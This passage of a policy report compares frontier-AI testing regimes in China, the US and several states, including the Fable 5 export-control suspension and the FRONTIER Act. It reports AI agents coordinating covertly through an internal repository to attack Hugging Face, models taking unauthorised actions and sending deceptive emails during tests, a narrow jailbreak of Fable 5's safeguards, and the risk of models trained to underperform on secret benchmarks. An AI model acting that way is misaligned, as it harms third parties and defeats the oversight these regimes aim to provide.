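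The AI Office also has no published risk limit to compare with a developer's. To reject a framework, it would have to argue that a risk the company called acceptable was not, which would amount to setting a limit itself. It could do this one company at a time, or it could publish minimum tiers for the four compulsory risks. Publishing tiers would be fairer to developers, who would know the standard in advance, and would stop them competing to set the loosest limit. Estimates of AI risk are probably too uncertain for a single numerical limit like aviation's, but the Office could instead describe what no model may do without strong safeguards.

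Either approach takes expert staff. The FAA had the power to reject Boeing's hazard rating for MCAS, but its staff didn't know enough about the system to use that power. The chairs called for 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit. They warned that its existing staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They recommended copying Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays unusually well for a government body and has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

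## China's fixed test quotas for generative AI

To launch a chatbot in China, a company must meet published minimums of 1,000 test questions and 90% acceptable answers. Under the European code, the developer decides how many trials make a sample "large enough".

TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published the numbers in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a revised version as a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect that November.

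### The quotas

The tests cover 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 include copyright infringement, breaches of privacy, harm to someone's health, and badly wrong answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

| | Quota |
|---|---|
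| Question bank | At least 2,000 questions, updated monthly |
| Questions per risk | At least 50 for each of the first 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14 |
| Questions sampled | At least 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software to check |
| Pass rate | At least 90% in both checks |
| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of 500, at least 300 sampled, at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | Bank of 500, at least 300 sampled, at most 5% refused |

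The requirement in the last row stops a company from passing with a model that refuses anything sensitive. Its question bank must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health.

The quotas have less legal force than they appear to. The 2024 document recommended the sizes of the question banks but required the sample sizes and pass rates. The 2025 standard requires the 90% pass rate but puts the other figures in an appendix marked "for reference". The standard as a whole is only recommended, as the T in GB/T indicates. But according to China Briefing, regulators often use such standards to judge whether a company has complied with binding laws, so ignoring the quotas would be risky.

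The drafters came from government bodies, universities and industry. They included the national computer emergency response team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and, for the 2025 version, DeepSeek. Companies that have to pass the test therefore helped write it. Neither document explains why the pass mark is 90%.

### Who has to file, and who checks

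Rules that the Chinese government issued in 2023 require any generative AI service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to go through a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this covers almost any chatbot or image generator open to the public.

China's trigger depends on who can use a service, whereas Europe's depends on the computing power used in training. A company has to file for a weak public chatbot but not for a far more capable model that it uses only for its own research. The rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can launch abroad while its filing is pending.

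By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the filing process, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert put the total at 796 two months later. Another 481 applications only had to register with a local office because they were built on models that had already been filed.

The company can run the tests itself or hire a third party. Under TC260-003, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance must sign an in-house report. The company submits the report with its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.

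The regulator then does its own testing. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the process based on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers. The company gives provincial officials accounts to try the model before launch. Some lawyers said the CAC had passed this work to outside agencies. If the officials don't like the answers, the company retrains the model and tries again, sometimes several times. One lawyer said it isn't really possible to fail, but a company can be stuck in this cycle for a long time.

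Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many companies now only have to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view for services open to the public. The company judges its own model first, but the CAC makes the final decision and can keep the model offline. A company that scores 90% must still pass the CAC's own tests, whose pass mark is not public.

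### What a 90% pass rate shows

Suppose a model gives 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions, just enough to pass. Its measured failure rate is 10%, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly

10% ± 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) ≈ 10% ± 1.9 percentage points

The true failure rate on questions like these is therefore probably between 8.1% and 11.9%. If the model answered a million such questions a day, it would give between 81,000 and 119,000 unacceptable answers. Even if it had passed all 1,000, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, or 3,000 unacceptable answers a day.

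A real service would do better than this, because most people ask about harmless topics such as homework or recipes. If only 1 question in 100 were as risky as those in the test, and the model never failed on the rest, a million answers would include about 1,000 bad ones. The test also scores the model's output before any filter removes the worst answers. But some users will try much harder than the testers did to get a forbidden answer.

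A thousand bad answers a day might be tolerable if they were mildly insulting or infringed someone's copyright, but not if they helped people make nerve gas. The standard sets a single 90% threshold for all 31 risks combined, so a model can fail one risk completely and still pass. For example, a bank of 2,000 questions might contain only 20 about endangering someone's physical or mental health. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 10 of them, and a model that got all 10 wrong would lose one percentage point.

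A company can also pass by luck. A model with a true failure rate of 11% has about a 17% chance of passing a single check of 1,000 questions. Neither document limits the number of attempts, and with fresh questions each time, the model has about a 43% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

### The case for fixed numbers

A start-up can read the standard and know how many questions to write, how many answers to check and what score it needs. On paper, at least, a large company can't use its lawyers to negotiate a smaller test. Fixed numbers also help a regulator with hundreds of services to process, since an official can quickly see that a company has sampled 600 questions instead of the required 1,000. Even so, one lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with the filings.

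Despite the fixed quotas, Bit Wise found that the procedures kept changing and that two companies could have quite different experiences. Companies can pay for help with the procedures, and China Briefing cites reported prices of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) per filing.

Equal treatment is also limited, because each company writes its own questions. A company that writes 2,000 easy questions can score higher than a more careful competitor with a safer model. The CAC receives the questions and could object, but giving every model the same secret test would be fairer. The government may be moving toward this. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that Chinese authorities have begun building a safety benchmark for AI models that covers problems such as data leaks and false answers.

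### Training for the test

A company that knows the format of a test can train its model to pass it. The 2025 standard suggests building a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model, and then testing the model again. This is sensible if the final test uses different questions, but the standard doesn't require that. If a company trained its model on the same questions that it later sampled for the test, a score of 99% might show only that the model had memorised the answers.

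Training for the test isn't always bad. If a model learns to handle every question about, say, ethnic hatred, including ones it has never seen, the standard has worked. Monthly updates to the question bank help show whether this has happened, provided the added questions are really new. The CAC's own tests also help, because the company can't train on questions it hasn't seen.

Companies also have little reason to exceed published minimums. The standard sets the same minimum number of test questions for a service with 500 million users as for one with 10,000 users. It requires the number of staff who monitor a service to suit the service's size, but has no similar rule for testing before launch.

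### Harmful content and catastrophic risks

The more serious objection is that the quotas test for the wrong risks in a frontier model. The list of 31 risks does not include biological weapons, malware or loss of human control. A model could score 100% by answering every political question correctly, without anyone having tested whether it could break into a power grid.

In its 2024 document, TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But it attached no test to that instruction, and the instruction is missing from the 2025 standard. In September 2025, TC260 included loss of control in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which recommends establishing an AI safety assessment system. The Carnegie Endowment (2025)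 cautions, however, that the science of measuring these risks is still immature, in China and elsewhere. Writing 50 questions that would reveal whether a model might escape its developer's control is much harder than writing 50 about gender discrimination.

Chinese researchers do test for some of these risks outside the filing system. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, describes work published in November 2025 by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes.

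In the same month, CAICT acknowledged that Chinese tests mainly check whether models comply with the country's laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks. It gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the harm unlikely to happen soon, though very severe. Official concern seems to have grown since then. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that a newer government framework warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI.

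The filing system could still help address catastrophic risks. Chinese officials already get access to models before launch and can delay a launch until they are satisfied, which the EU's AI Office can't routinely do. Chinese officials could use the same access to test whether models can help with weapons or hacking, if they had the expertise and decided it mattered. They would also need to set a much stricter pass mark and test models that never reach the public.

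### Plans for a law and life-cycle standards

China still has no national AI law and dropped a comprehensive one from its legislative agenda in 2025. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on such a law and create safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) reports that Wang also cited the year's AI safety incidents worldwide and called for countries to develop safety standards together.

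A standard covering a model's whole life cycle could require tests during development and before a company's own staff start using the model. The 2025 standard applies only to companies that provide a service to the public, although it already has rules for training data and requires companies to have a process for reassessing a model after important updates.

TC260 had already started on part of this. In spring 2026 it set up a working group on AI security, chaired by the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The group has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report by a European standards project in China, describes two mandatory standards the group is working on. One covers AI services that imitate human companions, and the group's leaders expect to publish it in April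 2027. The other covers AI agents from design to operation, and would require human intervention in high-risk actions and a way to shut an agent down in an emergency. Some participants objected that the definition of an agent was unclear and that binding rules might come too early.

Testing could also start to vary with risk. In July 2026, TC260 published a draft that sorts AI applications into five levels by the likelihood and severity of harm. According to China Briefing, the levels could later determine which applications need stricter assessment or a licence. That would fix one weakness of the current quotas, which are the same for a poetry generator and a medical adviser. But the draft grades applications instead of models, so it has the same gap as other proposals to regulate uses.

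Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the State Council, China's cabinet, the power to suspend the development or deployment of an AI system that poses an extreme risk, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. The government could then stop a dangerous model while it was still inside the company, before the filing rules applied to it.

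## United States security agencies and the 2026 executive order

In June 2026 the United States government used a power much like the one Zhou Hui proposes for China, although it had no law written for the purpose. The Commerce Department used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order stating that it authorised no licensing of AI models.

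Congress has not passed a general AI law, so the federal government relied on voluntary agreements, the 2026 executive order, and older powers such as export controls. Officials at Commerce, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the White House took part and often disagreed about who should be in charge.

### The Commerce Department's agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small unit of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had also renegotiated the two older ones. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

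The announcement disappeared from CAISI's website a few days later. Gold reports in *'It feels like early COVID'* that the White House asked for its removal because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump was planning to sign. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI kept testing models without publishing the results.

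### How the order works

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model was too good at hacking to release publicly. The model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. An early draft of the order would have made government review mandatory, and a draft that Trump abandoned in May allowed 90 days for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final version made the review voluntary and limited it to 30 days.

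The mechanism is in section 3 of the order, which the government published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026):

1. Security agencies build a classified benchmark that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
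3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Developers can check for themselves whether a model exceeds Europe's computing threshold, but the American benchmark is secret, so they have to ask the government whether it wants to test their model. Officials may share the results with developers "as appropriate".

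Thirty days contain 20 to 22 working days, about the same as the European benchmark and twice what METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. The European benchmark is an example of enough time, but the order's 30 days are a maximum, so a developer and the government could agree on three days and still comply. The order doesn't cover the number of trials or whether testers should get a version without safeguards.

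The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. This arrangement is well suited to the risk of hacking. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, a bank or power company with early access can fix its own systems before criminals have the same tool. The order also set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes.

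The process is incomplete as a safety test, though, because nobody has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The NSA director determines whether the model is powerful enough to be covered. If testers found something alarming on day 29, the order would not require the developer to fix it or delay the release.

### Risks the order leaves out

Biology skills don't count towards whether the order covers a model, so it would not cover one that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. Agencies could still test a covered model's biology skills during the 30 days. CAISI's own agreements are broader and could fill some of the gap. For example, government experts might have helped Anthropic with its difficult biology judgement on Mythos 5 in June.

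The order also does little about models still inside the company developing them. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI researchers traced their agents' attack on Hugging Face back to early May. Agents in a test of an unreleased model were struggling with security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Over time they used it to share partial exploits and divide the work. A review in the last month before release could easily come too late to prevent such an attack.

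Developers can also decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists this as a possible gap in coverage, along with a narrow definition of covered models and a review too short to find the risks. It also warns that federal systems could become a target if they hold sensitive details about models.

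### Why the government suspended Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like their 5.2 successors, they were one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the public, and Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

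Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon took its concerns to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who doesn't oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the letter imposing the export controls. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June.

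The letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would prevent any developer from releasing a new frontier model, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks.

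Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's weaker models.

If so, Amazon had found a gap in Fable 5's safeguards but no evidence that the model gave attackers anything new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. The government published no evidence of its own, so outsiders can't rule out that officials knew more. But running the same prompts on older models doesn't take long, and CAISI's staff could have done it before Lutnick sent the letter.

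There was still a case for acting first and testing later. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak, criminals might have used it during a week of testing, whereas the government could reverse a mistaken suspension. But the suspension was disruptive. It lasted 18 days, affected a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to defend networks.

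### How the suspension ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which Lutnick told Anthropic that it "no longer required" an export licence for the models.

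A block that works 99% of the time can still fail against someone persistent. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might detect the repeated attempts. The government therefore didn't insist on a perfect block, but it never said what it required. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick, who wrote only that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

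The two systems divided the five decisions quite differently:

| Decision | Under the executive order | In the Fable 5 case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The NSA director sets a secret threshold, and the developer chooses whether to take part | A report from Amazon |
| Risk tolerance | Nobody has to set one | Commerce, which published no standard |
| Testing depth | The developer and the agencies, within 30 days | Amazon before the suspension, then Anthropic and CAISI |
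| Judgement | Nobody has to make one | Commerce |
| Release decision | The developer | Commerce |

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls this "ad hoc governance". Amazon had alerted officials who weren't involved in the earlier safety evaluations, and the suspension wasn't based on a systematic comparison of models. Sexton asks whether a similar alert about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have led to a similar order, or whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to remove limits on military uses of its models.

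The evidence of unequal treatment is mixed. Sexton's claim that the two models had similar capabilities rests on a comparison of their programming skills, which doesn't show how well each could hack. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. OpenAI objected, and it released the model widely on 9 July. Anthropic, however, received an order rather than a request. Without a published standard, the government could not show that it was treating the two companies alike.

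Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models through a process set by law and "grounded in technical facts". When the controls ended, it promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and computing power for government testing.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework for reviewing models. On 4 August the White House went through the framework with Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and other companies, but decided not to publish it. That day, Forlini (2026) wrote in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it was unclear whether the text was final. Two days later, Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the framework.

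The public knows about the framework from leaks. According to Nolan, it covers closed models that have "state-of-the-art" abilities and present national-security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several parts of the government will review it.

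Officials who test a nearly finished model see roughly what the public will get, but a serious flaw is harder to fix at that stage. According to reports, the framework may also require companies to keep the model in a high-security environment during the review, log access to it and restrict their own employees' use. These restrictions resemble annawang's proposal for a waiting period before internal use, but they would begin much later in development.

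The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once the public has downloaded them. The most capable ones come from Chinese companies, which would have little reason to volunteer them to American security agencies. American developers of open models worry that customers may prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

Some officials defend the loose arrangements as a way to stay flexible while the technology changes quickly. Detailed rules about today's models could soon be out of date. That is a good reason to revise the framework often, but the government could publish each revision. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually worries about overregulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing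 regime".

### Britain's place in the queue

In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes one reason, "because they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives another, that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners.

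Testing can be dangerous. In July the British institute gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off important safeguards while testing their hacking skills. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. But models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had also broken into outside systems during the companies' own tests. The incident was therefore a poor reason to put the British testers second, though it showed that every tester should be more careful.

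Testing could also be less thorough if the British institute has to wait for American agencies to finish. If a developer has 40 days before launch and the agencies use 30 of them, the institute has 10 left. It has about three times CAISI's staff, and a second team may find weaknesses that the first missed.

Both companies complied with the request, although no law required them to. Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper, reports that Anthropic limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model. After the suspension of Fable 5, developers had good reason to take even an informal request seriously.

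By 11 October the administration had changed its mind and told developers they could give the institute early access again, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to maintain "robust internal controls", to have an independent external auditor assess whether they worked, and to set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about 10 people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi,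 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

An auditor could catch a company that ignored its own safety policy, which would be useful. But the accord, as reported, sets no limit on risk and doesn't specify how deep testing must go, so a company with lax controls could pass an audit by following them. Some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised. By November the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor the companies.

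The accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law, and a shared requirement to hire auditors could be a reasonable start. On the same day, however, Trump promised not to support "guardrails" on AI development.

### A testing centre without much money or independence

CAISI has about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, according to Gold. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Unpublished software flaws for hacking tests cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, so even $15 million would buy only 150 to 300 of them, with nothing left for salaries or computing. The executive order came with no new funding. Sexton thinks the centre needs at least $100 million a year.

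The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lost the job after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been the centre's acting director since then.

By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

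Critics worry that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring it more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. Because the centre no longer publishes its evaluations, outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had changed them. The FDA, by contrast, could put its standard in a public document when the White House held up its vaccine guidance in 2020.

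The centre also has no formal power over releases. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its technical staff as some of the best in Washington but points out that nobody in the government or at the companies is legally required to listen to them. Protecting their independence would therefore not be enough, because someone with authority over releases would also have to take their findings into account.

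### Secret tests and the NSA's two jobs

Security agencies have good reasons to keep some of their testing secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do badly on them and avoid further review. A realistic benchmark might also contain unpatched flaws that criminals could use. And some tests are hard for anyone outside government to run. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gives the example of checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

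These arguments support keeping the questions secret, but not the rest of the system. Criminals would gain little from knowing how long a review lasts, who makes the decision, or what results would lead officials to ask for a delay. The government could publicly describe the abilities that make a model "covered" without revealing how it tests for them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and argues that no outsider can catch a mistake. If the benchmark omits a kind of attack, the director is unlikely to notice.

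Like many regulators, the FDA both tells companies what evidence it wants and judges whether they have provided it. But it publishes its guidelines, and outside advisers discuss its decisions in public, so critics can see the standard and argue that it is wrong. They can't do that when the standard is secret, which makes the federation's objection much stronger against the NSA than it would be against the FDA. Even published standards can go unchallenged for years, as the FAA's assumption about pilots' reaction times did.

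The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as outside assessors. They have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, but it would let specialists check a secret benchmark without publishing it.

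These centres would be more independent of developers than of the government, because under the proposal the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. The centres could probably catch a technical mistake, but they might find it harder to resist pressure from the agency that funds them. Security agencies also want to use these models, so the NSA could be assessing a model that it hopes to use. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to national-security staff. Including some assessors with security clearances but no Pentagon funding would help.

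The choice of trusted partners should be less secret. Early access could give a company a commercial advantage as well as time to fix its software. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that officials could use their role in the selection against companies in conflict with the administration. The federation wants the government's standards institute to publish criteria for choosing partners. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill to move oversight to a civilian framework, wants AI governance in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

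## Outside verifiers in state laws and bills

The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan is co-sponsoring, would have private specialists licensed by the Commerce Department assess the largest AI developers. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier models, but only Illinois requires developers to use an outside verifier.

### What three state laws leave to developers

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, inspired New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three require developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, explains that the law lets AI companies design their own precautions because they have much of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence so that government bodies can check it. A developer in California therefore still chooses its own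 tests, risk limits and release dates.

New York's RAISE Act requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. But it doesn't require an outside assessment or specify who would be qualified to do one, as *Solving The RAISE Act Like a (fictional) New York Detective* points out. An earlier version required audits. According to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, that requirement disappeared during months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry.

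Illinois kept its audits, but the auditor checks only whether the company has followed its own framework. If a framework promises 300 trials of a dangerous task, the auditor can confirm that the company ran them but can't object that it needed 30,000.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against fixed quotas like China's, but a weaker one against independent evaluators, who can change their tests as the models change.

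### The Massachusetts proposal

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed a provision in *Senate No. 3224* (2026) that would require a large developer to hire at least one independent evaluator to assess each type of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. The evaluator would get access to unredacted documents and the developer's most capable models. It would make its own assessment of each risk and state whether it disagreed with the developer's assessment.

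The evaluator would also publish its own report, with redactions only for reasons listed in the law. This would give it more freedom than METR has when it evaluates Anthropic's models.

Even so, 120 days is a long time in this industry. Anthropic released Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within 153 days, so an evaluator reporting only as often as required might have issued just one or two reports in that time. The developer wouldn't have to wait for a report before releasing a model. The provision sets no limit on risk and gives nobody the power to block a release, so it relies mainly on publicity.

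The bill could also make the evaluations compulsory on 1 January 2027, before the state has a plan for evaluators' qualifications and funding. The attorney general would have a year after the act takes effect to produce one.

The Massachusetts provision that would require independent AI evaluations may never become law. It is part of an economic development bill, and the House version has no AI provisions (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators from both chambers have been working on a compromise since 30 July. If the chambers don't pass one by 5 January 2027, the bill fails.

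According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic supports the provision, while OpenAI prefers annual audits like those in Illinois and warned lawmakers about "fragmented oversight" across the country.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026 with four other members of the House, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

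U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) calls the outside specialists independent verification organisations. The process would work like this:

1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses the verifiers. Each applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan explaining its tests and methods.
2. A "very large" developer hires a licensed verifier. To count as very large, a company must have had more than $5 billion in revenue over three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.
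3. The verifier reports at least every six months, sending each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

Unlike an Illinois auditor, the verifier would assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models that only the developer's own staff use. The developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to its systems and employees. The bill doesn't specify a number of days or trials, so how thoroughly a model is tested would depend on the verifier's judgement and the plan Commerce had approved.

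The bill doesn't state who pays the verifier, but it says that the developer "shall retain" one, which suggests that the developer pays. It leaves the rules on conflicts of interest to Commerce. The bill bans result-based payments for the separate annual audits it requires, but not for verifiers, though Commerce could add such a ban.

The developer could also reject the verifier's recommendations. It would have to explain its response, but the bill doesn't directly require it to make the recommended changes. Commerce could write regulations that require them.

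### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act sets a risk tolerance by requiring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking into account how likely and how large each is. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property.

Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. If we value each life at $10 million, the expected loss is

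(1/1,000) × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $10 billion

and the model passes. If the chance were 1 in 300, the expected loss would be about $33 billion, and the model would fail. Nobody can yet estimate such a risk to within a factor of three, so two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions.

The test also allows more risk from a more useful model, whereas aviation's limit on catastrophic failures is the same however useful the aircraft is. Congress would be making a value judgment by allowing this tradeoff and leaving verifiers to quantify it.

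### The emergency order

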